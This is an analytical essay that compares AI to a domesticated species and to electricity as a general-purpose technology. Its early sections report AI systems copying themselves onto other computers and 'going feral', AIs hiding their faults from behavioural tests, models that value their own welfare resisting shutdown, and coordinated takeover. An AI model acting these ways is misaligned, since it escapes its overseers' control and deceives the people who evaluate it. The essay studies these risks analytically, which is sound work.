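Darling compares machines to horses, whereas Tegmark compares humans to them. Darling's comparison helps less with AGI. Horses stayed under human control because people managed their breeding and because horses could not understand or outwit their owners. Developers likewise control how AI systems are made today, but a system as capable as a person would be able to understand what its owners were doing.

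Even complete control over reproduction would not make AI safe. Boudry and Friederich note that some people breed dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill. Such systems would be domesticated, but they would still be dangerous because their breeders wanted them to be.

### When domestication would fail

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. Their 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They worry that the first could turn into the second. Selecting cows for milk does not make them harder to manage, but developers select AIs for intelligence, and superior intelligence allows people to control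 animals.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that people have spent decades selecting chess programs for greater ability, and the programs are no harder to control even though they far outplay any grandmaster. This shows that skill does not automatically bring a desire for power. But it is a poor test of control, because a chess program acts only on the board and has no information about its owner.

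Breeders can also fail because they judge an AI by its behaviour. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that behavioural tests tend to miss rare but catastrophic failures. An AI that understood the test could also hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to a purely evolutionary account, but Ngo thinks training could produce misaligned goals without natural selection, and an AI with such goals would have a reason to deceive its breeders. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument does not rule out disasters of this kind.

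A breeder who selects for one trait may also get another. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using groups of twenty AI agents that solved arithmetic problems. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, agents paid nothing for wrong answers but one unit for every token, or small piece of text, that they wrote. An agent there that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens each round would go bankrupt in the fifth. New agents replaced the bankrupt ones, each with an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt.

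After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the first market and fallen from 37% to 10% in the second. Nothing in the second market rewarded mistakes, but it favoured short answers, which were more often wrong because models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps. The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming.

These agents were domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because people wrote the rules that decided which prompts survived. The researchers chose two traits they already knew went together, and any real customer would notice that nine in ten sums were wrong. The same process would be more dangerous with a trait that customers cannot easily check, such as whether an AI reports its own mistakes.

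Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and a platform may favour models that hold people's attention even if the original developer favoured obedient ones. Boudry replies that thousands of separate breeders produced the medieval varieties of crops and dogs, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that AIs will all evolve in the same direction. But having many breeders offers little protection if they all sell to customers who like flattery, as in the example of the two firms.

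Domestication would end if AIs were to "go feral", that is, reproduce without permission. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 report of AI systems that copied themselves without explicit instructions, and a 2026 report of models that broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They say that this behaviour could lead to an ecosystem scenario, although evolution did not cause it. For copying to lead to evolution, the copies must also vary in ways that they pass on and that affect their survival.

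Boudry thinks that some AIs will probably go feral one day, by accident or because someone releases them deliberately. He agrees with his critics that they would be hard to eradicate, because attempts to delete them would spare those best at hiding, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria to multiply. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, with obedient AIs helping to hunt the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. He admits that humans are an exception, since they drove several species of large mammal to extinction, but he replies that those animals had no intelligent defenders, whereas people would have obedient AIs on their side. This defence works only if those AIs are about as capable as the feral ones and remain loyal.

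Feral AIs might behave well at first. A reader commented under Boudry's essay that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherited traits that humans had selected. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds a similar delay in a mathematical model. After human control ends, the AI population's alignment may for some time differ considerably from what natural selection will eventually sustain.

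In the model, the logarithm of the ratio between two types grows on average at a constant rate, the difference between their growth rates. Suppose a selfish type makes up 1% of the population and has a growth-rate advantage of 0.1 per generation. It would need about 46 generations to reach half the population (the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by 0.1). People would have about 46 years to notice the change if a generation lasted a year, but only about two days if the AIs copied themselves every hour.

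A regulator would therefore want to know early if a system was becoming able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to use in policy until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the agent system around the model as well as the model itself. This makes sense because a model with fixed weights can still be part of an evolving system, as the arithmetic agents were.

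### What counts as one AI

To apply Price's equation, a researcher must decide what counts as an individual. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the whole trained model, with its weights fixed. Training is then like the growth of a single organism, a comparison that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also makes, and evolution happens when people copy, modify or abandon finished models. By this count, the arithmetic experiment contained one individual, which never changed. Pilgrim and colleagues instead counted each agent with its own prompt as an individual, so there were twenty at a time. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, all the survivors descended from one founding agent.

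The individual could also be the persona, the character that a model presents to users. Suppose a property website runs 1,000 copies of one model. Half bargain for buyers under the name Anna, and half bargain for sellers under the name Ben. There is one AI if the individual is the set of weights, 1,000 if it is the running copy, and two if it is the persona. If the website later replaced the model but kept the names and characters, Anna and Ben would continue with different weights.

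The count affects whether AIs could act together against humans, as the comparison with a rival species suggests they could. Hendrycks notes that a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder helps relatives who share many of its genes. Copies of a model are more alike than any two bees, but that similarity may not lead them to make sacrifices for one another. Even identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, sometimes quarrel over an inheritance. Bees sacrifice themselves because of a long history of selection, which newly made copies do not have.

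Copies with the same goal will cooperate only if the goal does not refer to the copy that has it. Copies that all want a certain bridge to be built can work towards it together, but copies that each want to keep themselves running will compete for the same chips, even though their goals are worded the same way. The copies called Anna want a low price and those called Ben want a high one, at least while they follow their instructions. They might still share a deeper aim from their training, which is what worries people who fear a coordinated takeover.

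Ngo's claim that copies of an AI will be aligned if and only if the original is aligned makes most sense if the weights are the individual. The arithmetic experiment suggests some caution about this claim, because one model's average accuracy ranged from 10% to 94% depending only on the prompt. The experiment measured accuracy rather than alignment, but it shows that identical weights do not guarantee similar behaviour. If one copy does something harmful, a company that regards the weights as the individual has reason to withdraw every copy, while a company that regards each copy as a separate individual will first look for a fault in that copy's instructions.

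### Dependence on people

A program can copy itself in minutes, but it cannot make the chip it runs on. Advanced chips come from a few factories, which buy machines and materials from suppliers in many countries. Data centres need electricity, cooling and technicians who replace broken parts. The models that copied themselves onto other computers relied on machines that people had built and were maintaining. They were more like a virus, which reproduces using its host's cells, than a wild animal, which finds its own food.

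AIs could depend on human industry as a whole even if no particular person could turn them off, much as a virus depends on a host that can't choose to stop supporting it. People could also come to depend on AIs. Hendrycks expects some AIs to become embedded in power grids and financial systems, so that shutting them down would harm the people who wanted to do it.

As long as AIs need human workers, an AI that planned ahead would have a strong reason not to kill them, but much less reason to leave them in charge. Dictators depend on farmers for food and rule them anyway, and an AI with money could pay people to maintain its hardware.

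AI systems' dependence on people would end if machines could do all the necessary work, including mining, refining, making chips, repairing power stations and building more machines. Tegmark's robots, which build factories that make more robots, could do this. If even one step still required people, AI systems would remain dependent, although stockpiles of spare parts could delay the effects of losing human help. AI could become independent without anyone deciding that it should, because each company could automate its own part of the process to save money.

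Hendrycks suggests that people might deliberately preserve AIs' dependence on humans, for example by designing AIs that cannot function properly unless humans are doing well. He compares this to the partnership between corals and the algae that live inside them. The coral gives the algae protection and compounds they need, and the algae give the coral up to 90% of the organic material they produce. But Hendrycks doubts that humans would have much to offer an advanced AI in return. He thinks an artificial need for people might help for a while, until AIs evolved a way around it.

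### Moral standing

A species can be dangerous and still deserve moral consideration. Carlsmith's example is Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to protect his camp with an electric fence. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, even though they did not see him that way. Carlsmith objects that the words "tool" and "competitor" lead people to think about AI in terms of power and fear, and he wants more room for care, respect and curiosity. He also warns that developers train AIs to seem human, and that AIs may have incentives to appear more sentient than they are.

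Selection could make this problem worse. Hendrycks observes that people are more likely to preserve an AI that pleads with them not to turn it off, whether or not it feels anything. If people kept such AIs and discarded the others, pleading would become more common and be weaker evidence of what an AI feels. He recommends that governments give AIs no rights for the next several decades, because rights would make dangerous systems harder to remove. He also recommends that developers avoid building AIs that can suffer.

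On October 8, 2026, Anthropic took a small step towards protecting its models by announcing a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, which took effect on November 12. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026), the ban covers only extreme cases and does not apply to ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The ban is easy to defend under that uncertainty, since it restricts users very little and may prevent harm if the models can feel. Because it governs how users behave, Anthropic can still retrain or withdraw a model, so the ban largely avoids Hendrycks's objection to rights.

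Suleyman, who called AI a "new kind of digital species" in 2024, now opposes this kind of protection. According to Business Standard, he thinks AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026). He argued that models will become very hard to control if they are taught in training that their welfare matters.

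Suleyman's two positions are consistent if "species" was only a metaphor for what AI companions would be able to do. But people ask how they should treat a species, so the metaphor invites the concern for AI welfare that he now rejects. His argument about control does not depend on his view of consciousness. A model that had learned to value its own welfare might resist shutdown even if it felt nothing. That possibility gives developers a reason to be careful about what they teach a model to want, but it does not settle whether people may be cruel to it.

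## What a general-purpose technology is and how electricity spread

The electricity analogy comes from economic history. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades, as electricity's did. Economists class electricity, the steam engine and the computer as general-purpose technologies, and they have a theory of why the effects of such technologies are so large and take so long to arrive.

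### Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology by three features. Firms across most of the economy use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts *complementary innovation*, meaning further inventions or reorganisation in the sectors that use it. Paper clips have only the first feature. Almost every office has them, but a better paper clip would not lead anyone to redesign the office. Electric motors have all three. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's remark that the gains from motors went beyond cheaper energy, because flexible power let engineers design more efficient factories.

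In a simplified version of their model, z is the quality of the core technology, say the electric motor, and t is how far an industry has improved its own methods, say by redesigning its factories. V(z, t) is the value that results. The central assumption is:

∂²V / ∂z∂t > 0

The derivative ∂V/∂t is the gain from redesigning factories a little further, and the inequality means that this gain grows as motors get better. The order of the derivatives makes no difference, so a better motor is also worth more to an industry that has already redesigned its factories. Progress in either motors or factory design therefore increases the incentive to improve the other.

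This feedback can drive growth for decades, but it also gives each side a reason to hold back. Suppose a better motor and a new factory layout would each add $4 million of value alone, but $20 million together. Each costs $9 million, so making both would be worthwhile at a total cost of $18 million. The motor maker and the factory owner split any gain equally. Even if the motor maker invests, the factory owner would have to spend $9 million to raise its share from $2 million to $10 million, a gain of only $8 million. The motor maker faces the same choice, so neither invests.

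If each improvement cost $6 million instead, each firm would profit from investing if the other did too. A firm that invested alone would spend $6 million to gain $2 million, so both may wait for the other to go first, which delays the improvements. A credible promise to invest from either firm would be enough to get both to invest. If each improvement cost $9 million, promises would not help, and the firms would need a subsidy, a merger or a contract to share the costs.

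In general, an owner who keeps a share s of the value will redesign only until s × ∂V/∂t equals the cost of going further, whereas society would gain from continuing until ∂V/∂t equals that cost. Because the cross-derivative is positive, less redesign also lowers the return on better motors, so the motor maker invests less in improving them. The problem gets worse when many industries use motors. A cotton mill's motor purchases enlarge the market and help pay for better motors, which printers and carmakers will also use, but the mill has no reason to count their benefit when it decides how much to spend.

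The definition is rather loose. Other economists have used similar criteria to compile a list that includes waterwheels, railways, lasers, the internet and even the factory system. David and Wright worry that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. The definition also does not exclude a technology with goals of its own, so even if AI turned out to be a general-purpose technology, that alone would not refute Ngo's argument that it could take control from people.

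### From one shaft to many motors

The best-known history of electrification in this tradition is the economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". (A dynamo is a machine that generates electricity.) David was responding to a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow had noted in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In a longer version of the paper, *Computer and Dynamo*, David suggested that people in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos.

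Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881 and was selling electricity within a year, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* American manufacturers began to drive machinery with it in 1883. Nearly two decades later, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power for factory machines. The table combines figures from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), David and Wright's paper, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history on which David drew.

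| Year | Electric motors' share of the capacity for driving machinery in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | just under 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | about 78% |

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Devine explains how this arrangement constrained the rest of the factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work was done in. Belts passed between floors through holes that let fire spread. All the shafting turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

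At first, manufacturers replaced only the steam engine. In the 1890s a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, installed motors in its basement beside the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The owners had to put in wiring and a hydroelectric plant upriver, but almost nothing changed on the factory floor. The main benefit was that a mill no longer had to stand next to its source of power. Large factories that already had efficient steam engines had little reason to switch.

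The next arrangement, *group drive*, gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. A manager could stop one department without stopping the others. Owners had to sort their machines into specialised workshops to take full advantage of group drive, and some built new kinds of factory. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built one with six wings at right angles to the main block, where belts from a central shaft would have been very awkward.

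Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving would have reduced total costs by less than 1%. An owner who thought of electricity as a cheaper substitute for steam would reasonably have seen no need to switch quickly.

With *unit drive*, each machine had its own motor. Many engineers thought this was wasteful. Machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so one shared motor can be fairly small, whereas each separate motor must be large enough for its own machine's peak. Unit drive could require five to seven times as much motor capacity. But it let owners remove the shafts and rebuild the factory around the work. They could arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them, run cranes overhead, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings, since the roof no longer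 had to support heavy machinery. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories often produced 20 or 30% more after switching to electric drive, with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. His figures came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify and were pleased enough to talk about it at engineering meetings, so the average factory probably gained less. Even a much smaller increase in output would have been worth more than the savings on coal.

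Most owners still waited another twenty years. In a passage from his 1990 paper quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David attributes much of the delay to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". An owner with a sound steam-powered mill had already paid for it, so the mill had to cover only its running costs, while a new electric factory had to save enough to cover the whole cost of building it. Owners can therefore have reason to keep using a worse technology for as long as their old buildings last.

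Electricity also had to become cheaper. According to David, its real price fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, by 6.8% a year over the following decade, and by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920. In the early years most factories with motors generated their own power. Supplying them cheaply from outside required large power stations, long transmission lines and political change. David and Wright describe how state regulation of utilities largely replaced regulation by individual towns, and how utilities raised the money to connect whole regions.

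### The productivity gains of the 1920s

Economists measure these gains with *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. In the indexes Devine reproduces, output per hour of work rose by 72% in that decade. Output per unit of capital rose by 52%, after falling by about half over the previous forty years.

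David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests that the jump had a common cause and didn't come from a few exceptional industries. Industries that electrified more also tended to increase their output per unit of capital more. This fits Devine's account, because a factory that wastes less space and moves materials faster gets more from the same equipment.

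Electricity was not the only common cause, though. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use workers more productively, whatever powered their machines. Meanwhile, Ford's assembly line was spreading and businesses were investing heavily in new plants. David and Wright think these changes reinforced one another. If they are right, nobody can say how much electrification alone would have raised productivity.

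Britain electrified later than the United States, and its productivity growth also sped up. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. Britain did not need forty years of its own because it could copy methods that American firms had spent decades working out. But its gains were smaller than America's in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that this was partly because American high schools were producing many workers who could read instructions and adapt to new routines, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining without an adequate replacement.

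The forty-year delay depended on how long old factories lasted, how quickly power became cheap, and whether managers already knew how to use it, so it would not necessarily be the same for AI. David and Wright warn against using the history of the dynamo to predict the course of computerisation. They think it can show why disappointment with computers was premature, but not that a surge in productivity had to follow. The same obstacles may or may not slow AI, and some of them, such as the life of a brick building, have no obvious equivalent in software.

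### The productivity J-curve

David gives two reasons why productivity statistics may disappoint early on: few firms have adopted the technology, and some of its benefits don't show up in the figures. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, develops a third reason, which is that firms are making investments that statisticians don't count. Official accounts record an investment when a company buys a computer, but if its staff then spend a year learning to use the computer and reorganising the office around it, the accounts mostly record a year of wages and lower output.

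Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. In the second year it moves 20 of them to redesigning its processes around a new technology. In the third year they return to production, and the company makes 112 units.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 80 | 112 |
| Redesign work, valued at the goods forgone | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
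| Productivity with the redesign counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

In year 2, official figures would show a fall of 20%, although the workers were as productive as before, because nobody measured part of what they produced. In year 3, the figures overstate productivity. If investments normally earn 10% a year, the company should expect 2 units a year from the 20 it put into the redesign. The official figures count all 12 extra units as a productivity gain, but only the other 10 are. Measured productivity falls by 20% and then rises by 40%, while true productivity stays level and then rises by 10%. On a graph, the dip and later rise in measured productivity look roughly like a J.

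The size of the effect is uncertain because economists have to infer the hidden investment from other evidence, such as companies' share prices. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software would have put US productivity 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. If investors were too optimistic about technology companies, an estimate based on share prices would be too high.

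Real output can also fall in the early stages. In the model from Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new general-purpose technology draws resources into developing the complementary inputs it needs. Output grows slowly or declines until enough of these inputs exist, and then growth speeds up.

A dip in productivity does not guarantee a later rise. A company that spends a year redesigning its work around a useless technology will also produce less that year. David points out that a transition includes "blind alleys", which use up resources. The J-curve can explain why a good technology looks disappointing at first, but a bad one looks the same until enough time has passed for gains to appear. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data in which most early industrial users of AI did see improvements after the initial disruption.

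### Inventing first and adopting widely

If most of the gains come from reorganising work, the country that invents a technology may not be the one that benefits most. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks that economic power depends more on how widely a country uses general-purpose technologies than on whether it dominates the newest and fastest-growing industries, as many governments try to do. Wide use, he argues, depends on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technologies to local needs. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts through more of its economy and pulled further ahead.

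Ding's most recent case is Japan. In the 1980s, American policymakers feared that Japan would overtake the United States through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*), but it never did. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding's explanation is that the United States had a broader supply of programmers and computer scientists and used computers in more kinds of work.

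Ding's evidence includes statistics as well as case studies, but there have been only a few industrial revolutions, and other factors affected the outcome of each rivalry. Japan's share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s and its population was ageing, which might have kept it behind even if all its offices had adopted computers quickly. Britain's experience with electricity also suggests that wide adoption is not enough, although Ding would expect this where the necessary skills are scarce.

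Wellisz reports that Ding advises governments to train large numbers of engineers and help the whole economy adopt AI, rather than try to monopolise the most advanced systems, which no country can do for long. This advice depends on AI being a general-purpose technology like earlier ones, and Ding acknowledges that technological forecasting is speculative. The advice would be much less useful if a short lead in AI gave one country a lasting military advantage. It would also be incomplete if Tegmark were right about superintelligence, because a country could adopt AI more widely than any rival and still lose control of it.

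### Harms that nobody intends

A technology that stays under human control can still do great harm. People usually think of accidents, such as an electrical fire, or misuse, such as an attack on a power station. The political scientist Allan Dafoe draws attention to *structural risks*, which arise when a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives so that their reasonable choices together produce a bad result, even if no machine fails and nobody intends harm.

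Railways may have contributed to the First World War by allowing armies to mobilise in days. A government that waited while its neighbour mobilised risked defeat, so each had a reason to move early in a crisis, which gave diplomats less time. Historians disagree about how much this mattered in July 1914, since generals and politicians also made avoidable mistakes. The trains worked as designed, so better brakes or signals would not have reduced the danger.

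Electricity also caused structural harm. Power companies burned coal because it was cheap, and a family that switched on a lamp added a negligible amount of carbon dioxide. Over a century, such decisions made electricity generation one of the largest causes of climate change. A coal power station contributes to the problem even when it runs reliably and its operators have full control of it.

Larger regional networks could supply power for less, which rewarded companies for buying up their neighbours, and a few holding companies came to control much of the American industry. Samuel Insull's group collapsed in 1932, and hundreds of thousands of investors lost money. A jury acquitted Insull of fraud. In 1935, more than fifty years after Edison's first stations, Congress passed a law to break up the most complicated holding companies.

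Structural risk does not require AI to have goals. In the earlier example of two competing chatbot firms, flattery spread even though no model had the goal of gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power helps little here, because people may keep full control of every system and competition between them can still lead to an outcome most of them dislike.

Slow adoption helps, since it gives governments time to notice such harms. But the complementary innovations that eventually make a technology productive also make it hard to give up. In 1890 an American factory could easily have abandoned electricity. By 1930 many factories had no shafts or steam engine, and their layout only worked with a motor on every machine. If a government waits for clear evidence of structural harm, the economy may already depend on the technology causing it.

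## Whether AI will spread and raise output as electricity did

Electric motors took about forty years to transform American factories, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays however fast the models improve. The delays might be shorter for AI, because AI agents may be able to do some of the reorganising that people had to do for earlier technologies.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

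Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its economic effects into four stages. The table is based on slides Narayanan presented at the World Bank about their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same few approaches |
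| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Unreliability, and the last details that make a product usable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A language model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Someone has to turn the model into a product that doesn't invent court cases. Lawyers then have to learn when to trust it, and firms that charge by the hour have to decide how to bill for work that now takes minutes. Improving the model greatly reduces the problem of invented cases, but it hardly helps firms decide how to bill.

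The last stage can also stall for decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

Since they expect the later stages to set the pace, they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. This is consistent, but it means that testing their forecast requires evidence about how people use AI and what they produce with it, rather than benchmark scores.

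### How much people use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the economic effect depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

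GPT-5, released in 2025, chose automatically when to think, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models then rose dramatically. This complicates the example because part of the delay had come from the product's design. OpenAI removed that part with a single update, but no single change could have removed the shafts and belts from every mill in America.

The best-known figures on hours of use come from a national survey that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ran in August 2024. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. They estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which they calculated from hours of use rather than by measuring extra output. Each end of that range is exactly a quarter of the corresponding share of work hours, so the estimate amounts to assuming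 that people produce 25% more per hour with AI than without it.

People who think AI is spreading unusually fast note that personal computers took three years to reach 20% of adults, while generative AI reached 40% within two years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, while trying a chatbot costs almost nothing. They think AI may have spread more slowly than the computer did if one counts hours of use instead of users.

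Figures on AI use in the professions call for similar caution. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and about 12% in 2024.

These figures are old and mostly describe chatbots. Hours of use is a poor measure of agents, which keep working while the user does something else. Suppose an accountant spends half an hour a day instructing an agent, which then does bookkeeping that would have taken the accountant six hours. A survey would record AI use for about 6% of an eight-hour day. At a 25% gain per hour, that implies 1.6% more output. But the accountant still has 7.5 hours for other work, so the day could yield 13.5 hours' worth of work instead of 8, a gain of about 69%. Surveys that measure only time will increasingly understate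 the effect of AI, unless people spend much of the time they save checking the results.

Employment has also been hard to predict from AI's capabilities. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still wanted radiologists after that deadline passed. Narayanan's slides include a projection that demand for radiologists will grow for decades, though this could turn out as wrong as Hinton's prediction. Narayanan cannot identify a skill at which radiologists beat AI that would explain the demand, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

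### An AI rewrites a large program

In one software project, AI did work that might otherwise have delayed a change for years. The project, Bun, is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner created it in the programming language Zig, and his team kept having to fix crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in handling memory. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimated that a small team would need a full year to translate them, with other improvements on hold.

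Even that might have been optimistic. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how such projects usually overrun. The team keeps adding features to the old program and must then add them to the new one, so a nine-month estimate can become two years or more.

In May 2026 Sumner translated the code from Zig to Rust in eleven days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He and Claude first spent about three hours working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then he tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For the full translation he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. Whenever one copy wrote code, two others checked it for faults. These reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught errors that the Rust compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the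 same memory twice.

None of the code worked at first. Within two minutes of starting the full run, some copies were interfering with one another by setting aside or discarding changes in the files they shared. Sumner changed their instructions to forbid this. Further rounds fixed the compiler errors and then the failed tests. He spent most of the eleven days watching and correcting the process, the kind of supervisory work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to become more common.

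Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source. But the result does not depend on his word, because the programmer Simon Willison inspected Anthropic's coding tool and found the Rust version inside it. Willison (2026) concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

The example suggests that one of the main causes of electricity's slow spread may matter less for AI. Mill owners kept their steam engines partly because it was unprofitable to replace a factory that still worked. Large programs have been hard to replace for the same reason. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, said that programming languages used to lock projects in but increasingly do not. If old software becomes cheap to replace, firms will have less reason to put off replacing it.

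It is harder to say how far this extends beyond software. Bun came with tests that made about a million checks of what the program should do. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Claude could fail thousands of times without affecting any user, and each failure showed what to fix. A hospital reorganising its emergency department has no such tests and cannot try a thousand layouts without affecting patients.

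Passing tests is not always enough, even in software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by AI agents that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. Those agents were older than Fable 5, so the share may have fallen since.

The rewrite also kept Bun's architecture, because Sumner had asked for a mechanical translation that he planned to improve later. That makes it more like the Taftville mill, whose owners put electric motors in the basement and kept the old shafts, than like the later factories designed around the motor. It shows that AI can replace old equipment quickly, but not that AI can discover a better way to organise the work.

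Even so, much office reorganisation consists of changing software, such as connecting two sets of records or moving a paper form online. An AI agent might build a hospital's new scheduling system in a week, but the nurses would still have to agree to the shifts, and the managers would still have to agree on who oversees those shifts.

### Learning in the laboratory or through use

In *Lab vs. Life*, published in the newsletter Second Thoughts, Steve Newman suggests that the disagreement about speed depends largely on where AI can learn. Newman compares the chess program AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of playing itself, while Waymo's development goes back about twenty years. Both improved through repeated practice, but a car has to practise on real roads, where time passes at the normal speed and mistakes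 can kill people. Some problems are also hard to foresee. When many Waymo cars crowded into one parking lot at night, they began honking at each other and kept the neighbours awake.

If most valuable work is like driving, each generation of AI has to spread before developers can learn enough to build a much better one, so slow adoption would also slow invention. If most of that work is like chess, a laboratory could develop extremely capable AI before most firms had adjusted to the previous version.

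Narayanan and Kapoor think much of it is like driving. A lot of useful knowledge is a trade secret, or exists only in the habits of people who work together. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies rightly restrict. Products that do well in the developer's own tests can also fail in use. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

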